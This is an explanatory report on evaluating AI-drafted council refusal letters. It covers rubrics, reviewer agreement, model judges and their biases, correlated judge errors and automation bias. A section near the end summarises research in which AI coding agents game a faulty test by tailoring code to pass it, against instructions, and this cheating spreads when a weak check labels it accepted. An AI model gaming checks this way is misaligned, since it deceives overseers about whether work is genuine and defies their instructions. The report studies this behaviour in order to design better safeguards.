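Qualities such as clarity come in degrees, so reviewers need to know what each grade means. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, describes each grade of conversational quality, and an answer earns a grade only if it also meets the requirements of the grades below. The council could give a letter 1 for clarity if a reader can't find the reason for the refusal, 2 if the reader can find the reason but not what to do next, and 3 if both are clear on a first reading.

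Separating must-pass criteria from graded ones prevents an output's strengths from making up for a fatal fault. If the council instead gave up to ten points for each of the ten criteria and sent any letter that scored at least 80, it would send a letter with the wrong reason and the wrong appeal deadline as long as everything else was perfect. Under the standard above, either error would be enough to fail the letter.

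Each must-pass criterion added to a list reduces the share of drafts that pass. If a draft meets each of eight criteria 97 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, only 0.97<sup>8</sup>, or about 78 per cent, of drafts will meet all eight. AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, gives AI models projects built from thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met every criterion on just 3 per cent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The council should therefore reserve "must pass" for criteria whose failure would justify holding a letter back, and expect officers to correct a fair number of drafts.

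The same arithmetic makes published scores hard to compare. HealthBench Professional, a newer test of answers to clinicians' questions, gives partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 63.4 per cent for that model. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that an earlier OpenAI system outscored physicians whom OpenAI had asked to answer the questions in their own specialties, with unlimited time and access to the web. The physicians would have failed if the pass mark had been borrowed from a school exam. The council can set a more sensible threshold for clarity by first grading letters its own officers wrote. It might then require at least a 2 for every letter it samples and a 3 for nine in ten.

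A threshold can also stop being useful as AI improves. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares AI models on several medical tests, replaced the original HealthBench with HealthBench Professional because the original's scores no longer separated the models well. On HealthBench Professional, the ten highest-ranked models all scored higher on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions. The council should watch for a similar gap, since a single combined score could rise because the letters improved, even if the decisions behind them did not.

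In GDPval's first round in 2025, experts rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional on 47.6 per cent of tasks. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 per cent (Fortune, 2025). Newer tests of professional work are much harder. In November 2026, the best model scored 12 per cent on the test in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers fields such as law, finance and chip design.

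### Why criteria change once people use them

The council should test its standard on letters it did not use to write that standard. Officers will probably still want to change the criteria as soon as they start grading. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine practitioners build checks for an AI system that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets.

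Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. Participants also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns. Another, who noticed that the system sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike", was no longer sure whether that broke the rule against hashtags, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

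Shankar and colleagues conclude that people need criteria to grade outputs but can find those criteria only by grading. They doubt that more time would solve this, because new outputs keep raising new questions, as new cases do in court.

A study of nine people working for under an hour on an unfamiliar task is weak evidence about an experienced grants team, but later work is consistent with it. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both experts and ordinary users added criteria, often about formatting and readability, after seeing outputs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbots became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate, and often confused one criterion with another. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats drift as normal and describes a scoring tool that helps people derive their rules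 from outputs instead of stating them in advance.

It is harder to tell whether a particular change is an improvement. The two practitioners who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to fit what the system produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* raises the same doubt and describes it as more worrying with experts, whose criteria are supposed to come from their knowledge of the subject.

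An officer who reads Ms Reed's letter in the trial may question the sentence about the funeral director's invoice. If an invoice could change the decision, someone should have asked her for it before refusing. None of the eight must-pass criteria covers this, and nobody noticed the gap until there was a letter to read. The council would probably add a criterion to the decision part, which would clearly be an improvement: "The officer asked for any evidence that could have changed the result."

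By contrast, suppose most of the AI system's drafts leave out the applicant's own explanation, and the reviewers, tired of sending drafts back, start accepting letters without it. The reviewers should have to explain how this change would help an applicant. If their only reason is that drafts keep failing, the system is probably at fault.

Changing the criteria also makes earlier grades unreliable. If reviewers add the new criterion after grading 60 of 100 trial letters, the first 60 were graded without it and someone has to recheck them. One participant in the 2024 study instead failed an output he thought was acceptable, to be consistent with his earlier grades. To avoid this, the council can let reviewers revise the criteria freely on one batch of letters, settle the wording, and then measure the result on another batch.

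Somebody has to be responsible for the standard after the trial. The grants manager could approve changes, date each version and record the letter that prompted each change. She would review the standard when the council changes its policy or its AI model, and whenever several appeals succeed for the same reason. She could change how a letter explains the savings limit but not the limit itself, which the councillors set.

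### Measuring whether reviewers agree

If two reviewers grade the same letters differently, the letter an applicant receives depends on who checked it. Suppose two officers review the same 100 letters without conferring. They pass the same 70 and fail the same 10. They split on the other 20, with each failing 10 that the other passed. They agree on 80 letters, so their *raw agreement* is 80 per cent.

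Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. Each officer passed 80 of the 100 letters. Two people who passed letters at random at that rate would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance the officers covered:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

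Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The same raw agreement can go with very different values:

| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 |

In the last row, kappa is below zero even though the officers agreed on four letters in five. As *VABench* (2026) notes, kappa understates agreement when nearly all cases fall into one class, because chance agreement is then very high. *Exposía* (2026) provides a real example. Two instructors marked students' research proposals on 36 criteria, and their average agreement was 0.787 on a measure that gives credit for near misses, but 0.198 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. On several criteria, more than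 90 per cent of the marks were the same.

The low kappa in the last row still matters, because the officers never agreed that any letter was bad, and the point of the review is to find bad letters. This is easier to see from the letters that at least one officer failed. Both officers failed 40 of those 60 letters in the first row, 10 of 30 in the second and none of 20 in the third. The council should report this share along with raw agreement and kappa, and calculate all three for each criterion, since near-perfect agreement about appeal deadlines could hide serious disagreement about whether officers had considered the applicant's circumstances.

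Experienced professionals often disagree too. Experts who compared the same pieces of work for GDPval agreed 71 per cent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a test built by 182 experts in law and finance, shows that experts can disagree even when the criteria are good. Other experts who reviewed its criteria agreed 93.9 per cent of the time that they were clear and valid, but two experts judging whether answers met them agreed only 79.6 per cent of the time.

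### What a disagreement means

A split between reviewers may mean that the criterion is vague, but it may also mean that they had different information, that one of them slipped, or that they weighed the same facts differently. Kappa can't distinguish these causes. The officers have to go back to the 20 letters and explain their grades to each other, which might produce something like this:

| Cause | Letters | What the council should do |
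|---|---|---|
| One officer accepted a mention of the applicant's circumstances; the other wanted a reason | 9 | Rewrite the criterion and add an example |
| Only one officer had opened the bank statement | 5 | Give both the same documents |
| Both understood the rule and the facts but disagreed about funeral savings | 4 | Ask councillors to settle the policy |
| One officer missed a wrong date | 2 | Let software check the date |

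Rewriting the criterion would help with only nine of the letters. The four about funeral savings raise a policy question that the councillors should decide. If the manager added "savings for funerals count as available" to the standard, her reviewers would agree at once, but she would have decided the policy herself while appearing only to clarify the wording.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) supports looking at individual cases. It found that disagreement between physicians depended overwhelmingly on the case, and little on the individual doctor or on value-laden wording in the criteria. Missing information that someone could have supplied raised the odds of disagreement about two and a half times, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. These findings suggest that the council should first check whether its reviewers had the full file. But missing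 information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

How often graders agree also depends on the type of criterion. In *Autorubric* (2026), they disagreed about 28 per cent of the time on criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15 per cent on those that asked for a list or for depth. Reviewers who don't know what a criterion is for may also take it too literally. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes an annotator who had not met the people behind the criteria and read one criterion as forbidding any embellishment, which its designer had not intended. A sentence explaining the purpose of each criterion would be an easy precaution if the council used temporary staff.

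Rewriting the criteria until reviewers agree does not ensure that their judgements are right. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested an automated form of this rewriting with five AI models acting as graders. They found the criteria on which the models disagreed most and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them more clearly. On news summaries, one of three sets of material, agreement among the models rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, while rewriting other criteria had almost no effect. But the models came no closer to the experts' ratings. On medical conversations and chat, the procedure produced no clear gain in agreement, either among the models or with the experts. People may respond to clearer wording differently from models, but two officers could also agree on a shared mistake. The council needs a few letters that an experienced panel has already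 judged carefully, so that it can check whether its reviewers agree with the panel as well as with each other.

### High scores for bad letters

Any AI system or busy officer drafting letters to a written standard will tend to do well on what the standard measures and neglect the rest. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) borrows two terms from educational testing for faults in such a standard, or rubric. A rubric has *underrepresentation* if it leaves out part of its purpose, and *irrelevant variance* if it rewards something unrelated to that purpose.

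Underrepresentation often begins because some criteria are easier to check than others. Software can check the appeal deadline in every letter with almost no effort, but an officer needs several minutes to check whether a note responds to the applicant's circumstances. After a few months, the council's monthly report might contain only the figures that software produces, and show that 99.8 per cent of letters meet the standard. The manager can guard against this by listing unchecked criteria as unknown instead of leaving them out.

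Length often affects scores without reflecting quality. If a rubric gives points for each relevant fact, a longer answer has more chances to score. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length. The council's standard has the same weakness, since a four-page letter covering every clause of the policy could meet all eight must-pass criteria while burying the appeal deadline on page three. The clarity grade might reveal this problem, but only in the letters that a second officer samples. A one-page limit, with exceptions for complicated cases, would apply to every letter.

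Reviewers can also give high scores for the wrong reasons. Microsoft warns against rewarding confident or friendly wording when the content is wrong, or extra detail that introduces unsupported claims. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* tended to treat the number of sources as a sign of credibility, without asking whether the sources were genuine or relevant. A refusal that cites five paragraphs of policy may look better founded than one that cites only the relevant paragraph.

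The hardest failures to catch are outputs that meet every written criterion but miss the purpose. *DAYJOB* (2026), from the data company Surge AI, describes a client, Anna, who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked an AI agent whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly concluded that both dates met the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. The reply would have met a criterion that required only the right answer to her question. The Decoder reports a similar trend in AA-Briefcase, where stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources.

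The council's AI system could satisfy the criterion about further evidence by ending every letter with "new evidence may change our decision". That sentence is true but gives Ms Reed no useful information. The manager could rewrite the criterion to require a named document, but another empty sentence would satisfy the new wording too.

A better safeguard is to test the purpose directly from time to time. The council could give 20 letters to people who had no part in writing them, such as volunteers at an advice charity, and ask them why the applicant was refused, what she could do about it and by when. If a letter passes every criterion but its readers can't answer these questions, the criteria need revising. An AI system can't pass this test with a stock phrase, but the test takes too long to use on every letter and can't show whether the decision was right.

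### What to leave to an officer's discretion

Written criteria always leave something out, so some people would rather rely on experts. The education scholar Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that fixed criteria can mislead even skilled markers. A teacher may recognise an essay as brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on any of the listed qualities, because its strength lies in how they combine or in something the list omits. An experienced grants officer might likewise see that a letter is cruel even though every sentence is accurate and polite. If the council told her to grade only what is on the list, it would be ignoring the experience it hired her for. Officers who work through checklists all day may also stop noticing anything that isn't on them.

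One objection to discretion is that results then depend on who exercises it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared the marks that six AI models gave to the same answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the models scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on questions with a rubric and 0.466 on questions without one. Part of this gap arises because some rubrics allowed only two marks, which makes agreement easy. In a second, more informative experiment, the models' consistency was 0.888 when they had the official answer but no detailed criteria, compared with 0.880 when they had the full rubric.

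The experiment didn't test whether people work in the same way, but if they do, a few agreed examples of good letters might improve consistency more than another page of criteria. Examples also let an expert reviewer judge a letter as a whole by comparing it with them. But the models had an official answer to work from, and the council has none for Ms Reed's funeral savings. An example would settle her case only by assuming the answer.

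Fairness is another reason to write down what good output is. If an officer rejects a draft because it "doesn't feel right", nobody can correct the AI system that wrote it or check whether the officer treats every applicant's letter the same way.

The council can limit this problem by allowing discretion in only one direction. An officer could hold back a letter that meets every criterion, provided she writes down why, but could not send one that fails a must-pass criterion until she corrects it. If she corrects it the same day, the delay hardly affects the applicant. The manager would read the officers' reasons each month and could add a criterion if several had stopped letters on similar grounds. Some reasons will be too rare to justify a criterion, but officers could still act on them. For example, an officer who sees that Ms Reed's refusal would arrive on the morning of her father's funeral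 can hold it until the next day and extend the appeal deadline to match.

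## Using AI models to judge output

Checking a refusal letter against the council's standard takes an officer several minutes, so a second officer can recheck only a sample. A *model judge*, an AI model that scores or compares outputs, could check every letter. It receives the output, the criteria and any source material it needs, and returns a verdict. For Ms Reed's refusal, the council might supply the letter, the deciding officer's note and the criterion "the main reason is the one the officer recorded", and ask for a pass or a fail. A judge can also pick the better of two outputs, which would help the council choose between drafting systems.

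Most model judges are general-purpose language models, which can explain their verdicts. Newer *decision models*, such as TypeSafe AI's Jev, return only a probability for each permitted answer.

### How often judges agree with experts

The council can validate a judge by having experienced officers grade a sample of letters without seeing the judge's grades, then comparing the two sets. Liu and colleagues point out that without human grades, AI is evaluating AI with no outside truth to check against. Two officers should grade some of the same letters, because how often they agree shows how much agreement to expect from the judge.

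Raw agreement can make an AI judge look better than it is. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, raw agreement of 85 per cent corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa was lower partly because it corrects for chance agreement and partly because the raw figure left out comparisons that people had called a tie. On questions with an objectively correct answer, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on the preference benchmark but second from last on correctness, so a judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to how it would do on another.

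AI judges do best when a criterion specifies what to look for. In *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert and three AI judges graded responses to computer break-ins against the same checkpoints. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by at most one point on 98 per cent of checkpoints. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether replies broke a specific rule. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and human raters, and 0.76 between the raters themselves. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges scored AI-written scientific laws and also agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

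AI judges agree less with human experts when they have to choose between expert-level answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared AI judges' rankings of clinical tools with those of medical specialists. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.20. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts' ratings of plans for experiments had a correlation of 0.73 with each other but only 0.41 and 0.54 with the AI judge's ratings, although the margins of error overlapped.

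Some of this disagreement arises because some questions are more subjective than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used AI models to repeat 14 studies in which people had labelled texts, for instance for negative campaigning. Where people agreed less with one another, the models also agreed less with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), AI judges and people scored the same answers on three scales. The judges' agreement with people was 88 per cent as high as people's agreement with each other on task quality, but only 58 and 66 per cent as high on two more subjective scales. Subjectivity doesn't explain all the disagreement, however. Experts who compared literature reviews for *LitReview Arena* (2026) agreed with each other 86 per cent of the time on overall usefulness. On some other qualities, the AI judges agreed with each other but not with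 the experts, apparently because the judges rewarded fluency and formatting.

The council could therefore expect a good judge to notice when a letter gives a different reason from the officer's note, but should expect less help in deciding whether the letter's tone is cruel.

### Known biases

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve judges in seven languages by showing each pair of answers in both orders. On average, the judges chose the answer shown first both times in 15.0 per cent of comparisons and the answer shown second both times in 4.2 per cent. Even a consistent judge can have this bias. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Swapping the answers revealed the bias, which would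 have been missed if the comparisons had only been repeated in the same order.

The evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and length. Mikhailov and colleagues found that AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for people. On overall quality, the gap between AI judges and people grew to 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that several models preferred padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. An organisation therefore has to test the judge it uses, for example by adding empty sentences to letters and checking whether their grades rise.

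Judges may also favour models related to them. Mikhailov and colleagues found a preference of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of the twelve pairings they tested, and GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers in the clinical comparison. But *SecRespond* found little such bias, and *CAREBench* (2026), which grades replies for risks to children, found no strong pattern. Specific criteria may reduce the bias, since the preference in *PRIMEAPE* was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety.

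Asking a judge to explain its verdict doesn't solve these problems. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' explanations without seeing the answers being judged. Even when a judge had disagreed with the human label, readers could identify its verdict from 87 per cent of the explanations. The explanations clearly supported the verdicts, whether or not the verdicts matched the human labels.

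### What a pass rate means

Suppose the officers' grades show that a judge passes 95 per cent of good letters and 30 per cent of bad ones. In everyday use it passes 90 per cent of all letters. If *g* is the share of letters that are good, then:

*0.95g + 0.30(1 − g) = 0.90*

*g = (0.90 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.923*

About 92.3 per cent of the letters are good, slightly more than the pass rate suggests. In every 1,000 letters:

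| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good letters | 877 | 46 | 923 |
| Bad letters | 23 | 54 | 77 |
| All letters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Twenty-three of the 900 letters that pass are bad, or about 2.6 per cent. Nearly half of the letters that fail are good, so an officer should read them before anyone rewrites them.

The answer depends heavily on the judge's 30 per cent pass rate for bad letters, which is the hardest figure to measure because bad letters are rare. Officers would have to grade about 260 letters to find 20 bad ones. If the judge passed 6 of those 20, its true pass rate for bad letters could plausibly be between 15 and 52 per cent, and between about 1 and 7 per cent of all the letters it passes could be bad. The officers also have to check some of the letters the judge has passed, or they would never find the bad ones it misses. They could write bad letters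 on purpose, but those might be easier to catch than real ones.

The two rates may not hold for another drafting system. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to mark those of others. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it assesses. For the council, a pass rate above 95 per cent would be a warning that the rates may be wrong, because the formula would then put the share of good letters above 100 per cent.

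### Coverage, consistency and cost

The best argument for using a model as a judge is that it can check every output. Suppose the council sends 3,000 refusal letters a year and a second officer has time to recheck 300. A random 300 would contain about 23 bad letters. If the model judged all 3,000 and the officer rechecked the 300 it failed, those would contain about 162, so the officer would find seven times as many bad letters in the same time. The model would still pass about 69 bad letters, so the officer should spend part of that time checking a random sample of the letters it passed.

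Consistency is a weaker argument for using an AI judge, which doesn't get tired but may still change its verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items and got the same verdict on 71. The wording of the instructions also matters. When Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges under three wordings, the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. The council should therefore fix the wording before it validates the judge, and validate again if the wording changes.

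The price of AI judging is already very low. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, about 5,000 judgements cost a total of 6.3 cents with Jev and 29 to 325 times as much with three language models. If the council's letters were about as long as the texts in that study, checking 3,000 of them on eight criteria would cost about 30 cents with Jev and under $100 with the most expensive of the three. Validating the judge would cost much more than running it, because officers would need nearly 22 hours to grade 260 letters at five minutes each.

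A cheap judge that matches an expensive one may still often disagree with human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch found no significant difference in accuracy between Jev and the language models in most comparisons. But on essays by English learners, Jev gave the same grade as the human raters only 13 per cent of the time, and the three language models did so 14 to 30 per cent of the time. An individual human rater matched the average of the others 51 per cent of the time.

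### Why several judges may add little

AI models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using a panel of them as judges. If nine judges were each right more often than not and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right much more often than any one of them. But on one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

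In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this effect in a panel of nine leading models from seven families. In two tests, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. A fourth test used preferences between chatbot answers.

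Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of *effective votes*, which is how many independent judges would carry the same amount of information:

*effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In the first test, *r* was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
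|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choice of hypothesis | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Preferences | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

At the correlation in the first row, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items in the first test, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of the items. Independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Some of those items were ambiguous, so the majority of 100 people may not always have been right. But Kohli estimates that groups of people would have provided about twice as many effective votes on the same questions.

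More accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading judges from different companies, each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones raised the figure to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading judges alone. Judges with different designs can also share mistakes. The language models tested by Rao and Callison-Burch repeated 96 per cent of the mistakes about which Jev was most confident, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

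A panel of AI judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than every individual judge. Until an organisation has expert labels, it can't know which judge is best, and a panel protects it from choosing a bad one. Once it has the labels, it may find a single judge that does as well for a ninth of the price.

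Different evidence would help the council more than additional judges would. Nine models that read the same summary would all miss whatever it leaves out, such as the funeral.

### When evaluation becomes cheap

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption, because new uses become worthwhile. Hill asks whether the same will happen to machine evaluation. An organisation that can score every case may also use twenty criteria instead of three, check work at every stage and have one model check another. Evaluation would grow in this way only if there were enough unmet demand for checking and other costs, such as preparing evidence and dealing with exceptions, stayed low enough. Hill deduces that human review would grow as a result, but nobody has yet tested this.

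If each criterion wrongly fails 5 per cent of good letters, and these errors are independent, three criteria would wrongly flag about 400 of the council's 2,769 good refusal letters (14 per cent), and twenty would flag nearly 1,800 (64 per cent). The numbers would be lower if the same letters tended to fail several criteria, but the manager would still be under pressure to send fewer letters to officers.

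She could do this by changing a threshold. Suppose the judge scores each letter from 0 to 1, and 600 of the 3,000 letters score below 0.9 but only 200 score below 0.7. If she lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, 400 people's letters would no longer get a second reader, which would save the second officer about 33 hours a year at five minutes a letter. If Ms Reed's letter scored 0.8, it would be one of those 400. Hill warns that a threshold can assign decision rights in this way.

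A high score also doesn't guarantee that a letter is safe to ignore. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on criteria with several grades, the errors that Jev shared with the language models were most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, which are the ones a threshold lets through. Sending only the uncertain verdicts to a second model saved money in many cases, but it never improved accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge when the second model was similarly fast and low-priced.

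Organisations should therefore treat setting the threshold as a policy decision. A named manager should approve the threshold, knowing for each option how many letters would go to an officer and which applicants would lose a second reader.

### When a weak check accepts bad work

A check that accepts bad work may also encourage more of it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, including the faulty one.

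When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 94 per cent after they saw a teammate's cheat that the check had labelled as accepted. The label itself had an effect, because adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. A warning from an honest agent worked much better when the earlier cheat had no label, with 20 per cent of agents cheating after the warning, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was labelled as accepted.

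Even a good AI reviewer did not prevent all cheating. In one experiment, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed code still cheated. The rejected code may have shown them a method that worked. Vaid did not test whether removing that code from the record would reduce cheating.

About four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, but on a second problem every agent followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't show how often such cheating would happen in office work.

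The council could have a similar problem if its drafting system uses past letters as examples. Once a letter with the stock phrase "new evidence may change our decision" is on file as accepted, the system could copy the phrase into hundreds of others. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. The council could keep a few criteria out of the drafting system's instructions, and add a letter to the examples only after an officer has checked it against those criteria.

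## How well people catch AI errors and which review methods help

Software tests, statistical gates and model judges all pass their doubtful cases to a person. Whether this improves the council's decisions depends on how often its officers notice the system's mistakes and how often they overturn correct results.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The experiments measured different things, so they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it.

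Far fewer experiments also tested the AI on its own. In the 171 results that allow this comparison, from 54 experiments, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, then, there was no *human-AI synergy*, which is a combined result better than either achieves alone.

This test is hard to pass because the better performer is chosen after the results are in, whereas an organisation has to choose beforehand. It is also not always relevant. If an officer must decide Ms Reed's case for reasons of law or authority, the council needs to know whether AI helps the officer, which it usually does.

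Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. The 54 experiments that tested the AI alone may also be unusual. Removing eight outliers reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work in English, which leaves out many of the latest studies. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

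The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so a few odd experiments are unlikely to explain the shortfall, which has persisted with generative AI.

People and AI together sometimes do better than either alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded to a claim. The AI system did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, and reviewers who used it generally did better still. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, and its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them.

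### Professionals shown wrong advice

An average can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

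Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, but the course clearly didn't fully protect them from the AI's errors.

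Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 45.5 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 82.3 per cent when it was right. For inexperienced readers the figures were 19.8 and 79.7 per cent. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so at work, because such a high error rate in the suggestions would be unusual in a clinic and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

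A system can also mislead people by what it leaves out. Sánchez also reports a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent without its help and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors, but it suggests a risk for a council whose system lists "concerns" about each file. If the list for Ms Reed's file is empty, an officer may look less carefully for the funeral.

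People can also trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7 per cent of cases where they had started with the right answer. Telling staff to distrust the system to counter automation bias may therefore lead them to reject more correct advice than wrong advice.

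The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found both problems when it tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the 2023 experiment, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had no AI help. Others saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

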